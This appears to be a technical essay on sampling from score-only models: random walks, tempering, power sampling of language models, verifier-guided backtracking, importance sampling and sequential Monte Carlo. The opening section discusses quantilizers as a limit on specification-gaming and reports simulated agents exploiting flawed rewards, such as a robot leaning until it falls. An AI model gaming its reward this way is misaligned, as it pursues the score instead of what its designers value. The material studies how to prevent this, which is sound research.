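A 10 percent risk of a crash is unacceptable, and lowering the bound to 0.1 percent at q = 0.01 would require couriers who crash only once in 100,000 journeys. The bound also weakens rapidly over repeated choices, where MIRI says ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. A planner that quantilizes each of ten turns at q = 0.1 could make a particular route up to 10^10 times as likely as it was before, so it should quantilize whole routes instead.

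The quantilizer's guarantee also assumes that harm is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studies cases where the stated reward leaves out part of what the designer values. If the missing part can be hugely positive as well as hugely negative, the trusted actions may look harmless on average only because the benefits and harms cancel out. Choosing from only a slice of those actions can then keep the harms and discard the benefits. Carey proves that the quantilizer's guarantee holds when the missing part has an upper limit, and that only pure imitation gives a guarantee when the missing part has no limit in either direction.

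### The missing samples

A quantilizer is easy to run with a generator for γ. One can draw 1,000 routes, rank them and pick one of the best ten at random. A score-only model of how couriers behave can't supply those draws, and to find the top 1 percent from its scores, one would need to know what fraction of Z the better routes make up in total. Ranking the routes is also a problem because expected utility is an average over outcomes, but ranking errors don't affect the bound.

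If the quantilizer samples from an approximation of γ, whether by random walks or by reweighting another proposal, the bound depends on the probability of harm under that approximation. When the approximation is within total variation distance δ of γ, this probability could be as high as 0.001 + δ, and the bound is 100 times that. An error of 0.0001 raises the bound from 0.10 to 0.11. An error of 0.05, which would be good enough for many purposes, raises it to 5.1, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

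Records of real journeys are the best substitute, because they are true samples from the trusted distribution. Carey used human demonstrations this way, ranking them by the stated reward and training a network to imitate the best ones. But a log of 1,000 journeys contains only ten in the top 1 percent, and possibly none of them fits today's destination. The network must generalise from those ten, and the bound doesn't cover its mistakes.

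### What the limits cost

Critics object that such limits reduce performance. Even with accurate scores, a quantilizer by design passes over the best plan it has found, and it will almost never find one that no human courier would think of. MIRI concedes that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces a powerful system's benefits as well as its risks.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximiser learned to lean until it fell over. In another, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers achieved better true performance than the maximiser in all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. These results support limiting maximisation more than they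 support quantilizers in particular. According to the essay *When to use quantilization*, quantilizing beats imitation when some fairly common actions are much better than average, which fits these results.

The main reply to the critics is that some of the lost performance exists in the scores but not necessarily in the world. In tests by Huang and colleagues on school mathematics, caution reduced the improvement by 0.7 percentage points with the largest grader, which was within the margin of error, and prevented a loss of 6.5 points with the weakest. Their lower bound also means that no way of selecting drafts with an imperfect verifier can guarantee finding good answers when the generator produces them rarely enough. The objection still applies where the scores are known to be accurate far from ordinary behaviour, as when a proof checker grades a mathematical proof. In such cases an unlimited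 search risks little, and a quantilizer tied to what people usually write would miss most of the value.

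## Drawing approximate samples with random walks

Sampling plans or outcomes in proportion to their weights limits the damage from a moderately wrong score, but a score-only model offers no direct way to sample. A common workaround is a random walk over outcomes. Each step compares only two weights, so the walk can run without the normaliser. If it runs for long enough, it visits each outcome in proportion to its weight, but it is hard to know how long that takes.

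### Metropolis–Hastings

The standard walk comes from a 1953 paper by Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues, which W. K. Hastings generalised in 1970. From the current outcome x, the walk draws a candidate y from a proposal distribution q(y|x). Writing w for an outcome's weight, exp(−energy), it moves to y with probability

$$A(x \to y) = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{w(y)\,q(x\mid y)}{w(x)\,q(y\mid x)}\right\}.$$

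If the walk rejects y, it stays at x and counts x again. Turning the weights into probabilities would divide both w(y) and w(x) by Z, so Z cancels in their ratio. The two q terms correct for proposals that are more likely in one direction than in the other.

On route A, the courier's model gives weights of 90 for an on-time delivery, 9 for a late one and 1 for a crash. Suppose the walk proposes each of the other two outcomes half the time. It accepts a move from an on-time delivery to a crash with probability 1/90, and always accepts the reverse move. If 90 percent of steps start at an on-time delivery and 1 percent start at a crash, then 0.5 percent of all steps go from an on-time delivery to a crash (0.9 × 1/2 × 1/90) and 0.5 percent go back (0.01 × 1/2). Every pair of outcomes balances in this way, so a walk that has reached the right proportions keeps them.

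This walk quickly approaches the correct probabilities. If it starts at a crash, the probability that it is at an on-time delivery is 82 percent after three steps and within 0.03 percentage points of the correct 90 percent after ten.

With three outcomes, one can calculate how close the walk is to the target distribution after a given number of steps. In general, Metropolis–Hastings guarantees convergence only in the limit, under mild conditions, mainly that the proposals can eventually reach every outcome. To guarantee accuracy after a finite number of steps, one needs a bound on the mixing time, and such bounds exist only for particular kinds of model, such as Ising models with weak interactions.

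### Langevin dynamics

When outcomes vary continuously, random proposals nearly always land somewhere implausible. Langevin dynamics, introduced earlier as a way to train energies, avoids this by moving each outcome y by −(λ/2)∇E(y), towards lower energy, and then adding Gaussian noise with variance λ. With infinitely small steps, the walk would settle on the target distribution exactly. With steps of finite size λ, it settles on a slightly different distribution. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each step multiplies y by 1 − λ/2 and adds noise with variance λ, so the variance settles at

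$$\frac{\lambda}{1-(1-\lambda/2)^2} = \frac{1}{1-\lambda/4}.$$

The samples should have a variance of 1, but the walk gives 1.03 at step size λ = 0.1 and 1.33 at λ = 1. From λ = 4 upward, the walk never settles. The error is worst for rare outcomes. At λ = 1, the chance of landing more than four standard deviations above the mean is 27 in 100,000, when it should be 3. Running the walk for longer doesn't reduce the error. Halving λ roughly halves the excess variance, but the walk then needs twice as many steps to cover the same distance.

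The usual correction is to treat each Langevin step as a Metropolis–Hastings proposal. The proposal distribution q(y′|y) is a Gaussian centred on y − (λ/2)∇E(y) with variance λ, and the acceptance rule above removes the bias for any step size. The rule requires the energy, so it can't be applied directly to a diffusion model that supplies only gradients.

Langevin dynamics has a finite-step guarantee when the energy is convex and has a single mode. Two walks that start in different places but use the same noise get closer at every step. For the bell curve, each step multiplies the distance between them by 1 − λ/2, so at λ = 0.1 the distance falls about 170-fold in 100 steps. For a convex energy whose curvature is at least m everywhere, the multiplier is at most 1 − λm/2 if λ is small enough. The starting point therefore stops mattering after a predictable number of steps, leaving only the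 bias from the step size.

### Crossing between modes

A walk that changes outcomes a little at a time can get from one mode to another only through the improbable outcomes between them. The crossing time grows roughly as the exponential of the energy barrier. If the easiest path climbs 15 units above the mode, the outcomes at the top have e^−15 times the weight of those at the mode, and the walk crosses about once in 3.3 million steps. At a thousand steps a second, a crossing takes nearly an hour, while a barrier of 30 units would take about 340 years.

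Barriers tend to grow with the size of the model. In an Ising model where each of 100 streets interacts equally with every other, the modes are mostly clear mornings and mostly blocked ones. To get from one mode to the other, a walk that changes one street at a time has to pass through mornings with 50 blocked streets. At interaction strength β = 1.2, the most likely number of blocked streets is about 15 times as probable as 50. At β = 1.6, it is about 10 million times as probable. With 200 streets and the same β, the most likely number is tens of trillions of times as probable as 100.

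The problem isn't visible in the walk's output. If crashes form a separate mode, a walk that starts from an ordinary journey will produce a varied series of ordinary journeys, and the estimated risk of a crash will be zero. Running many walks doesn't fix this. If half start from recorded crashes and none can cross between modes, the estimate will be 50 percent, because the starting points alone determine it.

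Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, studied such trapping in models like BERT, which predict a hidden word from the words around it. Their walk hides a random word, draws a replacement from the model's prediction at temperature τ, and repeats. They consider a region of texts that holds at most half the probability and in which every change leading out scores at least Δ below the current word. For a vocabulary of |V| words, they prove that

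$$\text{mixing time} \ \ge\ \frac{e^{\Delta/\tau}}{4|V|}.$$

With 30,000 words and Δ = 15, the bound is 27 steps at temperature 1 but 89 million at temperature 0.5. In the experiments, some walks stayed in one cluster of texts for hundreds or thousands of steps. Pairs of walks with different starting passages and jointly drawn random choices usually met quickly at temperatures above about 2, but did not meet within 10,000 steps at low temperatures.

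Sana and colleagues also prove that the walk mixes in about n log n steps for texts of n words if the combined influence of the other words on any one word is small enough. They estimate that BERT meets this condition only at temperatures above 10, roughly ten times the temperature at which it produces coherent text. So this guarantee doesn't apply at ordinary temperatures, even where the walk seems to mix fast.

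They also found a problem with models that only predict each part from the rest. If you replace two words in a sentence, the total change in log-probability should not depend on which word you change first. In five such models, the two orders differed by 0.64 to 0.80 on average, or a factor of about two in probability, so no distribution over whole texts fits the predictions. The walk still settles on some distribution, but nobody specified it. An energy function doesn't have this problem, because its weights always define the target.

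### Tempering and annealing

Raising every weight to a power b below 1 flattens the distribution. At b = 0.2, a barrier of 15 shrinks to 3, which a walk crosses about once in 20 steps instead of once in 3.3 million. But the walk then samples from the flattened distribution rather than the one the planner needs.

Parallel tempering runs several walks at once, with powers ranging from a low value (the "hot" end) up to 1 (the "cold" end). Now and then, two neighbouring walks propose to exchange their current outcomes, and accept with probability

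$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left[(b_{\text{cold}}-b_{\text{hot}})(E_{\text{cold}}-E_{\text{hot}})\right]\right\},$$

where the energies are those of the outcomes that each walk holds. Both normalisers cancel. If the powers are 1 and 0.5 and the energies are 10 and 14, the exchange happens with probability e^−2, or 14 percent. If the hot walk holds the outcome with the lower energy, it always happens. The walk with b = 1 still has the right target distribution, and it can now reach another mode by receiving an outcome from a hotter walk.

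Neighbouring powers have to be close enough for exchanges to succeed. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, calculate how long an outcome takes to travel from one end of the ladder to the other and back. With K walks and a constant exchange rate a, the average is

$$K\left(1+(K-1)\,\frac{1-a}{a}\right)$$

rounds of exchanges. For four walks, that is 16 rounds if half the exchanges succeed and 112 if a tenth do. Larger models have a wider spread of energies, so they need more walks to keep the exchange rate up.

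Annealing uses a single walk and gradually raises b to 1. It is good for searching for a low-energy outcome, but it can get the shares of the modes badly wrong. Suppose a narrow mode has 10 outcomes with energy 0 and a broad mode has 1,000 outcomes with energy 5. At b = 1, their total weights are 10 and 6.7, so the narrow mode's share is 60 percent. At b = 0.2, the totals are 10 and 368, and its share is 2.6 percent. If the walk stops crossing between the modes at around b = 0.2, only 2.6 percent of annealed walks will end in the narrow mode.

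Parallel tempering would eventually correct that share because exchanges continue, but narrow modes slow it down too. The hot walks have to find a narrow mode before they can pass it on, and flattening the distribution makes them less likely to land in it. An accident that requires a very specific combination of events may be one narrow mode among trillions of ordinary outcomes, and the hot walks then have almost nothing to guide them to it.

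Neither parallel tempering nor annealing has a general guarantee of accuracy after finitely many steps. Parallel tempering preserves the target distribution, but whether it mixes faster depends on how well the hot walks mix and how often exchanges succeed. Annealing converges to the target only if the schedule is slow enough for the walk to keep crossing between high-probability regions. For the Ising models built from digital signatures, no efficient schedule can work.

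### Sampling from sharpened language models

Language models have become the main testing ground for these walks, although they are generators. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, start from the observation that reinforcement learning seems to make a model concentrate on answers that it already considered likely. They try to get the same effect without training, by sampling from the power distribution

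$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{Z_\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1,$$

where p(x) is the model's probability for a whole answer x. The model can draw from p one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can't draw from p^α in this way, because Z_α sums over every possible answer, so the sharpened target is score-only.

Lowering the model's temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately, which gives different results from sampling the power distribution. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. The first opening leads to one complete answer, with probability 0.4, and the second leads to three, with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, the power distribution gives the first opening a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it picks the first 57 percent of the time. Low-temperature sampling squares each opening's total probability, giving weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and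 0.6² = 0.36, so it picks the first 31 percent of the time.

Karan and Du's walk builds an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it takes ten Metropolis–Hastings steps. Each step picks a random position, resamples everything after it at a low temperature, and accepts or rejects the result. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, solved with α = 4.

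| Method | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low temperature alone gave most of the improvement over ordinary sampling, and the walk added four to six points. On MATH500, the walk generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiple grows in proportion to the answer's length, so an answer ten times as long would take about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du point out that their guarantee holds only in the limit and that the mixing time may be exponential.

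Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, argue that rewriting from a random position wastes most steps. If a proof commits to its strategy at token 20 of 2,000, only about 1 percent of proposals start early enough to change it. They instead rewrite from positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped, and adjust the acceptance rule to keep the target the same. In their tests on MATH500, this raised the same model's score from 73.1 to 79.0 percent, but a newer model gained less than one point. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also focus on uncertain positions, though their sampler is only approximate.

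Zhou and colleagues also prove a finite-step guarantee in a simplified setting. If every answer involves k decisions, their walk gets within ε of the target in a number of steps proportional to k log(1/ε), however many tokens the answer has. Choosing positions at random takes at least about T/b steps, where T is the answer's length and b is the position of the first decision. But the theorem assumes that all answers are almost equally probable under the power distribution. If their probabilities can differ from equal shares by a factor of e^η, the bound grows by a factor of e^{2η}, so it is of little use for a target with a few dominant answers.

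Theodoropoulos and colleagues found that the original implementation has an error that running it longer would not remove. It rewrites an answer only up to its current length, so answers can get shorter but never longer. In a two-token example where the error can be calculated, the faulty walk ends at a total variation distance of 0.5 from the target. A corrected walk, which can write up to a fixed maximum length, is within 0.01 after ten steps. They then added parallel tempering, in which walks exchange answers. With Qwen3-8B, four walks with exchanges solved 88.0 percent of MATH500, compared with 86.0 percent for four walks without exchanges and 85.6 percent for a single walk that generated the same number of tokens. On a set of programming problems, running the four walks together took 3 percent longer than a single walk and used 3.7 times as much memory.

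These results measure how often the answers are right, not how well the samples match the target. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) examined the samples in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. In 400-step runs at high α, Karan and Du's walk accepted almost no moves except those that increased likelihood, and it stagnated instead of exploring. Talwar et al. report that a form of best-of-N that periodically keeps the likeliest partial answers achieves most of such samplers' gains. They also trained a model to match the power distribution much more closely, but its gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. They conclude that power sampling helps because it finds likely answers, whether or not it samples them in the right proportions.

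Zhou and colleagues found that their walk beat best-of-N in 11 of 12 comparisons using about the same number of tokens, which seems to conflict with this. However, their best-of-N chose among finished answers, so the disagreement may only be about which kind of selection a walk should be compared with. Neither result shows that any of these walks had converged.

Convergence matters little if a planner only needs a good answer. But if it needs the probability of harm, even perfect samples from a sharpened distribution would be misleading. With α = 4, the outcomes on route B have probabilities proportional to 0.6⁴, 0.3⁴ and 0.1⁴, so the chance of a crash falls from 10 percent to 0.07 percent. A planner can therefore use sharpening to choose plans, but shouldn't apply it to the outcomes of a plan.

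### Backtracking with an imperfect verifier

A walk can have a finite-step guarantee on a hard target if something else supplies information about how partial answers will turn out. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, present such a walk, called VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking). Their target has the same form as Dai and Du's target for verifiers:

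$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\tau(y),$$

where π_ref is a base model that writes an answer y in H steps, and τ is the weight that the verifier's grade gives the finished answer (1 or 0 for pass or fail).

A process verifier grades partial answers. The ideal grade is the average weight that the base model would earn by finishing the answer from there:

$$V^*(y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\tau(y_{1:H}) \mid y_{1:h}\right].$$

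With this value function, sampling from the target is easy. Each element is drawn with probability proportional to the product of its probability under the base model and the value of the resulting partial answer. In practice, a network has to learn an approximation V̂ from completed drafts, and errors in V̂ can accumulate along the sequence.

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*. The base model picks each letter with equal probability, and the verifier accepts any string without a *c*, so the target is a uniform distribution over strings of *a*'s and *b*'s. Suppose V̂ is exact except that it is 10 percent too high whenever the latest letter is an *a*. Step-by-step sampling then picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 percent, instead of 50 percent. The total variation distance between the output distribution and the target is about 0.19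 for strings of 100 letters and about 0.98 for strings of 10,000, at which point the two distributions barely overlap.

A verifier may also detect a mistake only one step after it happens. Its grades then don't help choose the next element, but they do show whether the previous choice was bad. A sampler can use that information only if it can go back.

VGB treats partial answers as nodes of a tree and walks on it in both directions. At each step it does the following.

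1. With probability 1/2, it stays where it is.
2. Otherwise, it gives the option of deleting the last element a weight of V̂(y_{1:h}), and the option of adding each possible element y_{h+1} a weight of π_ref(y_{h+1} | y_{1:h}) V̂(y_{1:h+1}).
3. It picks one of these options in proportion to its weight.

The walk can't delete at the root or add at a finished answer. After a fixed number of steps, it returns the current node if that node is a finished answer, and otherwise starts again.

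In the letter example, 51.2 percent of VGB's moves are deletions when the latest letter is an a, compared with 48.8 percent when it is a b. VGB adds too many a's, but it also deletes them more often than b's, and the two errors cancel.

The errors cancel exactly because each link in the tree has the same weight from both ends. Multiplying the weights of all the options at y_{1:h} by π_ref(y_{1:h}) doesn't change their proportions, and it gives the link between any partial answer z and its parent the weight π_ref(z)V̂(z), whichever end the walk is at. A walk with this symmetry spends time at each node in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished answer y has only one link, with weight π_ref(y)τ(y) if the final grade is exact. In the long run, finished answers therefore appear in the target proportions, and errors in the middle of the tree affect only the speed.

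Sinclair and Jerrum's walk turns approximate counts into samples. It is the special case of VGB in which the base model is uniform and the verifier returns pass or fail, so the value function amounts to a count of acceptable completions.

Rohatgi and colleagues' main theorem assumes that V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of V* for every partial answer, and that the final grade τ is exact. It then suffices to run

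$$T = \tilde{O}\left(H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\log(1/\delta)\right)$$

steps, where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The walk ends at a finished answer with probability at least 1/(8(1+ε)H), and in that case its distribution is within δ of the target in total variation. Each step costs at most one evaluation per possible next element. With the restarts, a finished answer takes on the order of H³ steps, which a modified walk can reduce to H².

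For 100 letters and ε = 0.1, the walk needs about 13 million steps, ignoring the hidden factors, whereas drafting whole strings until one passes would take about 4 × 10^17 drafts. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.00005 takes about 3.3 times as many steps. With a distance of 0.05, the samples could miss rare outcomes entirely, and the smaller distance guards against this.

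A trained verifier is unlikely to be accurate for every partial answer. A second theorem requires only that V̂/V* and V*/V̂ each average at most 1 + ε over partial answers drawn from the target, and doesn't need exact final grades. The number of steps rises to Õ(H⁵(1+ε)⁶/δ⁴), and the guarantee weakens from closeness to coverage. Except for a set of answers with total probability δ under the target, VGB produces each answer with at least

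$$\frac{\delta}{48H(1+\varepsilon)^2}$$

times its target probability. With H = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, an answer could be about 116,000 times rarer than it should be, and answers making up 5 percent of the target could be missing entirely. This is enough to find good answers by running best-of-N on VGB's output, but not to estimate a risk.

A small mean squared error in the estimated log-values is closer to what regression usually achieves, but it cannot replace these conditions either. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee useful coverage over many steps from that condition alone, even though a similar condition is enough for grading finished answers.

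Their experiments use a faster version that stops as soon as it reaches a finished answer. The theorems don't cover this version, because stopping then can bias the output. One test uses the Dyck grammar, the set of correctly nested bracket strings. They trained a small language model on strings of 32 brackets, 80 percent of them square, then had it complete an unfamiliar opening of 16 round brackets. They compared VGB with methods that generate several candidate blocks at a time and choose among them by estimated value. No setting of those methods beat VGB on both the share of correct completions and the number of different ones. On 12 unfamiliar openings, VGB also matched the target proportions better than step-by-step sampling did, once the value function had been trained for a few rounds.

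In the code experiment, a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Over 20 runs of 1,000 valid test cases each, the error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for step-by-step sampling. The two methods were about equal in the types of object they used and in the share of distinct test cases. The benefits of VGB generally required more computation.

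VGB needs a base model that can sample next steps and whose probabilities are known. A language model that drafts delivery schedules qualifies, so VGB can help when a good generator is paired with a verifier that only grades. It doesn't help with a score-only world model, which can't sample next steps. A fair coin toss for each of the 100 streets could serve as the base model, but the value function would then have to estimate, to within a modest factor, the total weight of all mornings that begin with a given pattern of blocked streets. These totals are normalisers with some variables fixed, and in general they are as hard to compute as the samples are to draw.

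## Reweighting proposals and training a sampler

A random walk reaches each outcome from the one before, so it can stay in one mode for an impractically long time. To avoid this, a planner can draw outcomes independently from a proposal, a distribution that is easy to sample, and then discard or reweight them to match the target. The computation this takes depends on coverage, the extent to which the proposal gives comparable probability to every outcome that matters under the target. A planner can also train a network to serve as the proposal or to replace the target.

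### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws an outcome x from a proposal q and accepts it with probability w(x)/(M q(x)), where w(x) is the outcome's weight and M is a constant large enough that w(x) ≤ M q(x) for every outcome. The chance of drawing and accepting x is q(x) × w(x)/(M q(x)) = w(x)/M. This is proportional to the weight, so the accepted outcomes are exact samples from the distribution proportional to w.

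Suppose the proposal for route B picks each of the three outcomes a third of the time. The largest ratio of weight to proposal probability is 120/(1/3) = 360. With M = 360, the method always accepts an on-time delivery, accepts a late one half the time and accepts a crash one time in six. It keeps 56 percent of its draws, and among those, the three outcomes have the correct probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent.

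With the smallest valid M, each accepted sample takes C draws on average, where C is the largest value of p(x)/q(x) and p is the target distribution. Finding that M can be hard, because the largest ratio may belong to an outcome nobody has thought of. Suppose the proposal is correct except that it gives a crash a probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.01. Then C is 1,000. A planner that sets M from ordinary journeys will accept every draw, and crashes will still appear only once in 100,000 draws.

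### Whole sequences and single steps

A proposal can cover the target well at every step of a sequence but very poorly over the whole sequence. Suppose the proposal independently makes each of H streets clear or blocked with equal probability, while the target puts all its probability on mornings when every street is clear. For any one street, "clear" is only twice as probable under the target as under the proposal. For the whole morning, the ratio is 2^H, or 1.27 × 10^30 for 100 streets. Even if the target instead blocks each street independently one morning in ten, the ratio for an all-clear morning is 1.8^100, or about 3 × 10^25.

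Rohatgi and colleagues compare rejecting whole sequences, which takes as many draws as the sequence-level ratio, with rejecting one element at a time, which takes roughly the step-level ratio multiplied by H. For the all-clear morning, step-by-step rejection takes about 200 draws instead of 10^30. But it is exact only with the ideal grade for every partial sequence. With approximate grades, errors can build up, as they did in the example with strings of letters.

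### Importance sampling and its blind spot

Importance sampling needs no bound M, because it keeps every draw and gives it an importance weight of w(x)/q(x). The average importance weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, and a weighted average of the draws estimates any expectation. With the uniform proposal on route B, the importance weights are 360 for an on-time delivery, 180 for a late one and 60 for a crash. Their average is 200, which equals Z, and crashes account for 60 of the total 600, or 10 percent.

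If the proposal equals the target, every importance weight equals Z. The worse the match, the more a few draws dominate the average. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which for n draws with importance weights v_i is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

On route B, 1,000 draws from the uniform proposal are equivalent to about 725 exact draws. When the proposal uses a coin toss to decide whether each street is blocked, but each is actually blocked one morning in ten, it takes about 3 × 10^21 draws to get one effective sample.

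The effective sample size can be high even when the estimate is badly wrong, although a low value is a reliable warning. In the earlier example, a crash has probability 0.01 under the target and 0.00001 under the proposal. The chance that 10,000 draws contain no crash is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90 percent. All the draws then have the same importance weight, so the effective sample size is a perfect 10,000, but the estimated risk is zero instead of the true 1 percent. In most of the other runs, one crash appears, with about 1,000 times the importance weight of an ordinary journey. This raises the estimated risk to 9 percent, which is also far from the true value, and reduces the effective sample size to about 1 percent of the draws.

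In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) reports that a sampler that reproduced one of eight modes exactly had an effective sample size of about 99 percent, even though it missed 87 percent of the target's probability. Networks trained on the same target had effective sample sizes between 91 and 97 percent but reached only two of the eight modes.

Comparing estimates of Z can reveal missing modes. Xu proves that when a sampler never enters some modes, its importance weights average to Z multiplied by the share of probability it reaches. In the run with no crashes, the estimate would be 99 percent of the true Z. A second estimate from another method could reveal that gap if it were accurate to better than 1 percent. The comparison cannot detect a sampler that reaches every mode in the wrong proportions, because its importance weights still average to Z, but the effective sample size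 does fall in that case.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects a sequence while it is still being written. It works on N partial sequences at once, called particles.

1. Extend each particle by one element drawn from the proposal.
2. Weight each particle by how much the new element changed its estimated worth.
3. Draw N particles from the current ones with replacement, in proportion to these weights. This copies the promising particles and drops the others.
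4. Repeat until the sequences are complete.

The product of the average weights from all the steps is an unbiased estimate of Z. Drafting whole strings was impractical in the earlier example of 100-letter strings without a *c*. Sequential Monte Carlo instead drops about a third of its particles at each step and replaces them with copies of the rest. With 100 particles, it produces 100 acceptable strings by drawing 10,000 letters.

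Those strings are not independent. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) points out that resampling gives the final samples a shared history. In the letter example, any two of the 100 final strings have about a 78 percent chance of descending from the same particle at the first letter. With 1,000 particles, the chance is 14 percent.

A score-only world model can't draw the next element, but the same method can be run along a series of flattened targets. The particles start from a nearly flat distribution, with every weight raised to a low power b. At each stage the method raises b, multiplies each particle's weight by exp(−(increase in b) × E), resamples, and runs a short random walk from each particle. This corrects the earlier annealing error, which left 2.6 percent of walks in a narrow mode that should hold 60 percent. Going from b = 0.2 to b = 1 multiplies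 the weight of particles in the broad mode by e^−4 relative to those in the narrow one, which restores the 60 percent. But this works only if at least one particle is already in the narrow mode, and with 100 particles there is a 7 percent chance that none is.

### Learning to look ahead

The weights in step 2 are only useful if they reflect how a partial sequence will turn out. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to predict this. Their target multiplies a language model's probability p₀ for a text by a potential φ, such as a classifier's probability that the text is toxic. A twist function ψ_t estimates the average potential a partial text will earn if the model finishes it, which is the same quantity as the ideal grade of a process verifier. The weight of a particle at step t is

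$$\frac{p_0(s_t\mid s_{1:t-1})}{q(s_t\mid s_{1:t-1})}\cdot\frac{\psi_t(s_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(s_{1:t-1})},$$

where s_t is the new token, and the last step uses the true potential φ in place of ψ. The estimate of Z therefore stays unbiased even if the twists are poor, although poor twists make it noisy.

Zhao and colleagues train the twists by raising ψ on partial texts from the target and lowering it on partial texts that the current twists favour. Maximum likelihood training of an energy uses the same contrast. The approximate target samples come from sequential Monte Carlo itself. The twists also provide a better proposal, which draws each token in proportion to p₀ × ψ. This proposal is easy to normalise because doing so requires only a sum over the vocabulary.

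They tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, looking for stories with more than a 99 percent chance of being toxic. Generating stories until one appeared could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and importance sampling from the model generally found none. The twisted proposal gave accurate estimates of Z with orders of magnitude fewer samples than sequential Monte Carlo needed with the model as its proposal. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) builds on this by using a learned proposal to find bad outputs and then training the model to make them less likely.

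The accuracy claim relies on lower and upper bounds on log Z. The logarithm of the estimate, averaged over runs, lies below log Z. If one exact target sample is available, a modified run that always keeps that sample gives an average above log Z. The gap between the two averages is an upper bound on the sum of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences between sampler and target in both directions. A planner can rarely get an exact sample for a score-only model, except on small test cases.

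Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the error of sequential Monte Carlo with N particles:

$$\text{total variation distance} \le \sqrt{\frac{H^2\, C_{\text{act}}\,(C_{\chi^2}+1)}{N}},$$

where H is the number of steps, C_act is the step-level ratio, and C_χ² measures the error of the look-ahead function (zero if it is perfect). For the strings of 100 letters, C_act is 1.5. Even with perfect look-ahead, guaranteeing a distance of 0.05 takes 6 million particles, and guaranteeing 0.00005 takes 6 trillion. The backtracking walk VGB needs only about three times as many steps for that improvement, but its steps must run one after another, while particles can run in parallel.

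The slow improvement with N matters a great deal when estimating rare harm. Golowich and colleagues show that an outer round of rejection sampling makes the error fall exponentially instead, provided the look-ahead is within a constant factor of the truth everywhere. A better proposal also helps. According to *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026), with the ideal proposal, one particle can be enough if the look-ahead is sufficiently accurate, but that proposal is harder to run.

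Golowich and colleagues found that sampling with 32 particles beat best-of-32 on most of the mathematics problems they tested. However, a more accurate look-ahead function did not lead to more correct answers, and answers were often more accurate when the estimated errors were larger. In a separate task where they could control the target, the quantities in their theorem predicted the sampling error. Success at solving problems is therefore weak evidence that a sampler reproduces its target.

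### Variational samplers and dropped modes

All the methods above pay for each new sample. A learned sampler pays most of the cost in advance, by training a network that turns random noise into outcomes. The most common approach, variational inference, minimises the reverse KL divergence from the network's distribution q to the target p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log q(x) + E(x)\right] + \log Z.$$

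The expectation needs only the sampler's own draws and their energies, and log Z is a constant that training can ignore.

This objective barely penalises a missing mode. Suppose a sampler for route A omits crashes, which have probability 0.01, and otherwise gets the proportions right. Its probabilities for the other outcomes are the true ones divided by 0.99, so its reverse KL divergence is −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats. It never produces a crash, however many samples the planner draws. A second sampler has the correct crash rate but produces late deliveries 15 percent of the time instead of 9. Its divergence is 0.019 nats, so training favours the first sampler.

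Once a sampler has dropped a mode, further training does little to restore it. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* that a mode contributes no gradient if the sampler never draws from it.

The forward KL divergence instead averages log(p/q) over samples from the target, and it is infinite if the sampler gives crashes zero probability. But if the sampler gives them a probability of 0.00001, the divergence is only 0.06 nats. Estimating it also requires samples from the target, which the planner lacks. If the planner uses approximate samples that contain no crashes, training will not penalise the sampler for omitting them.

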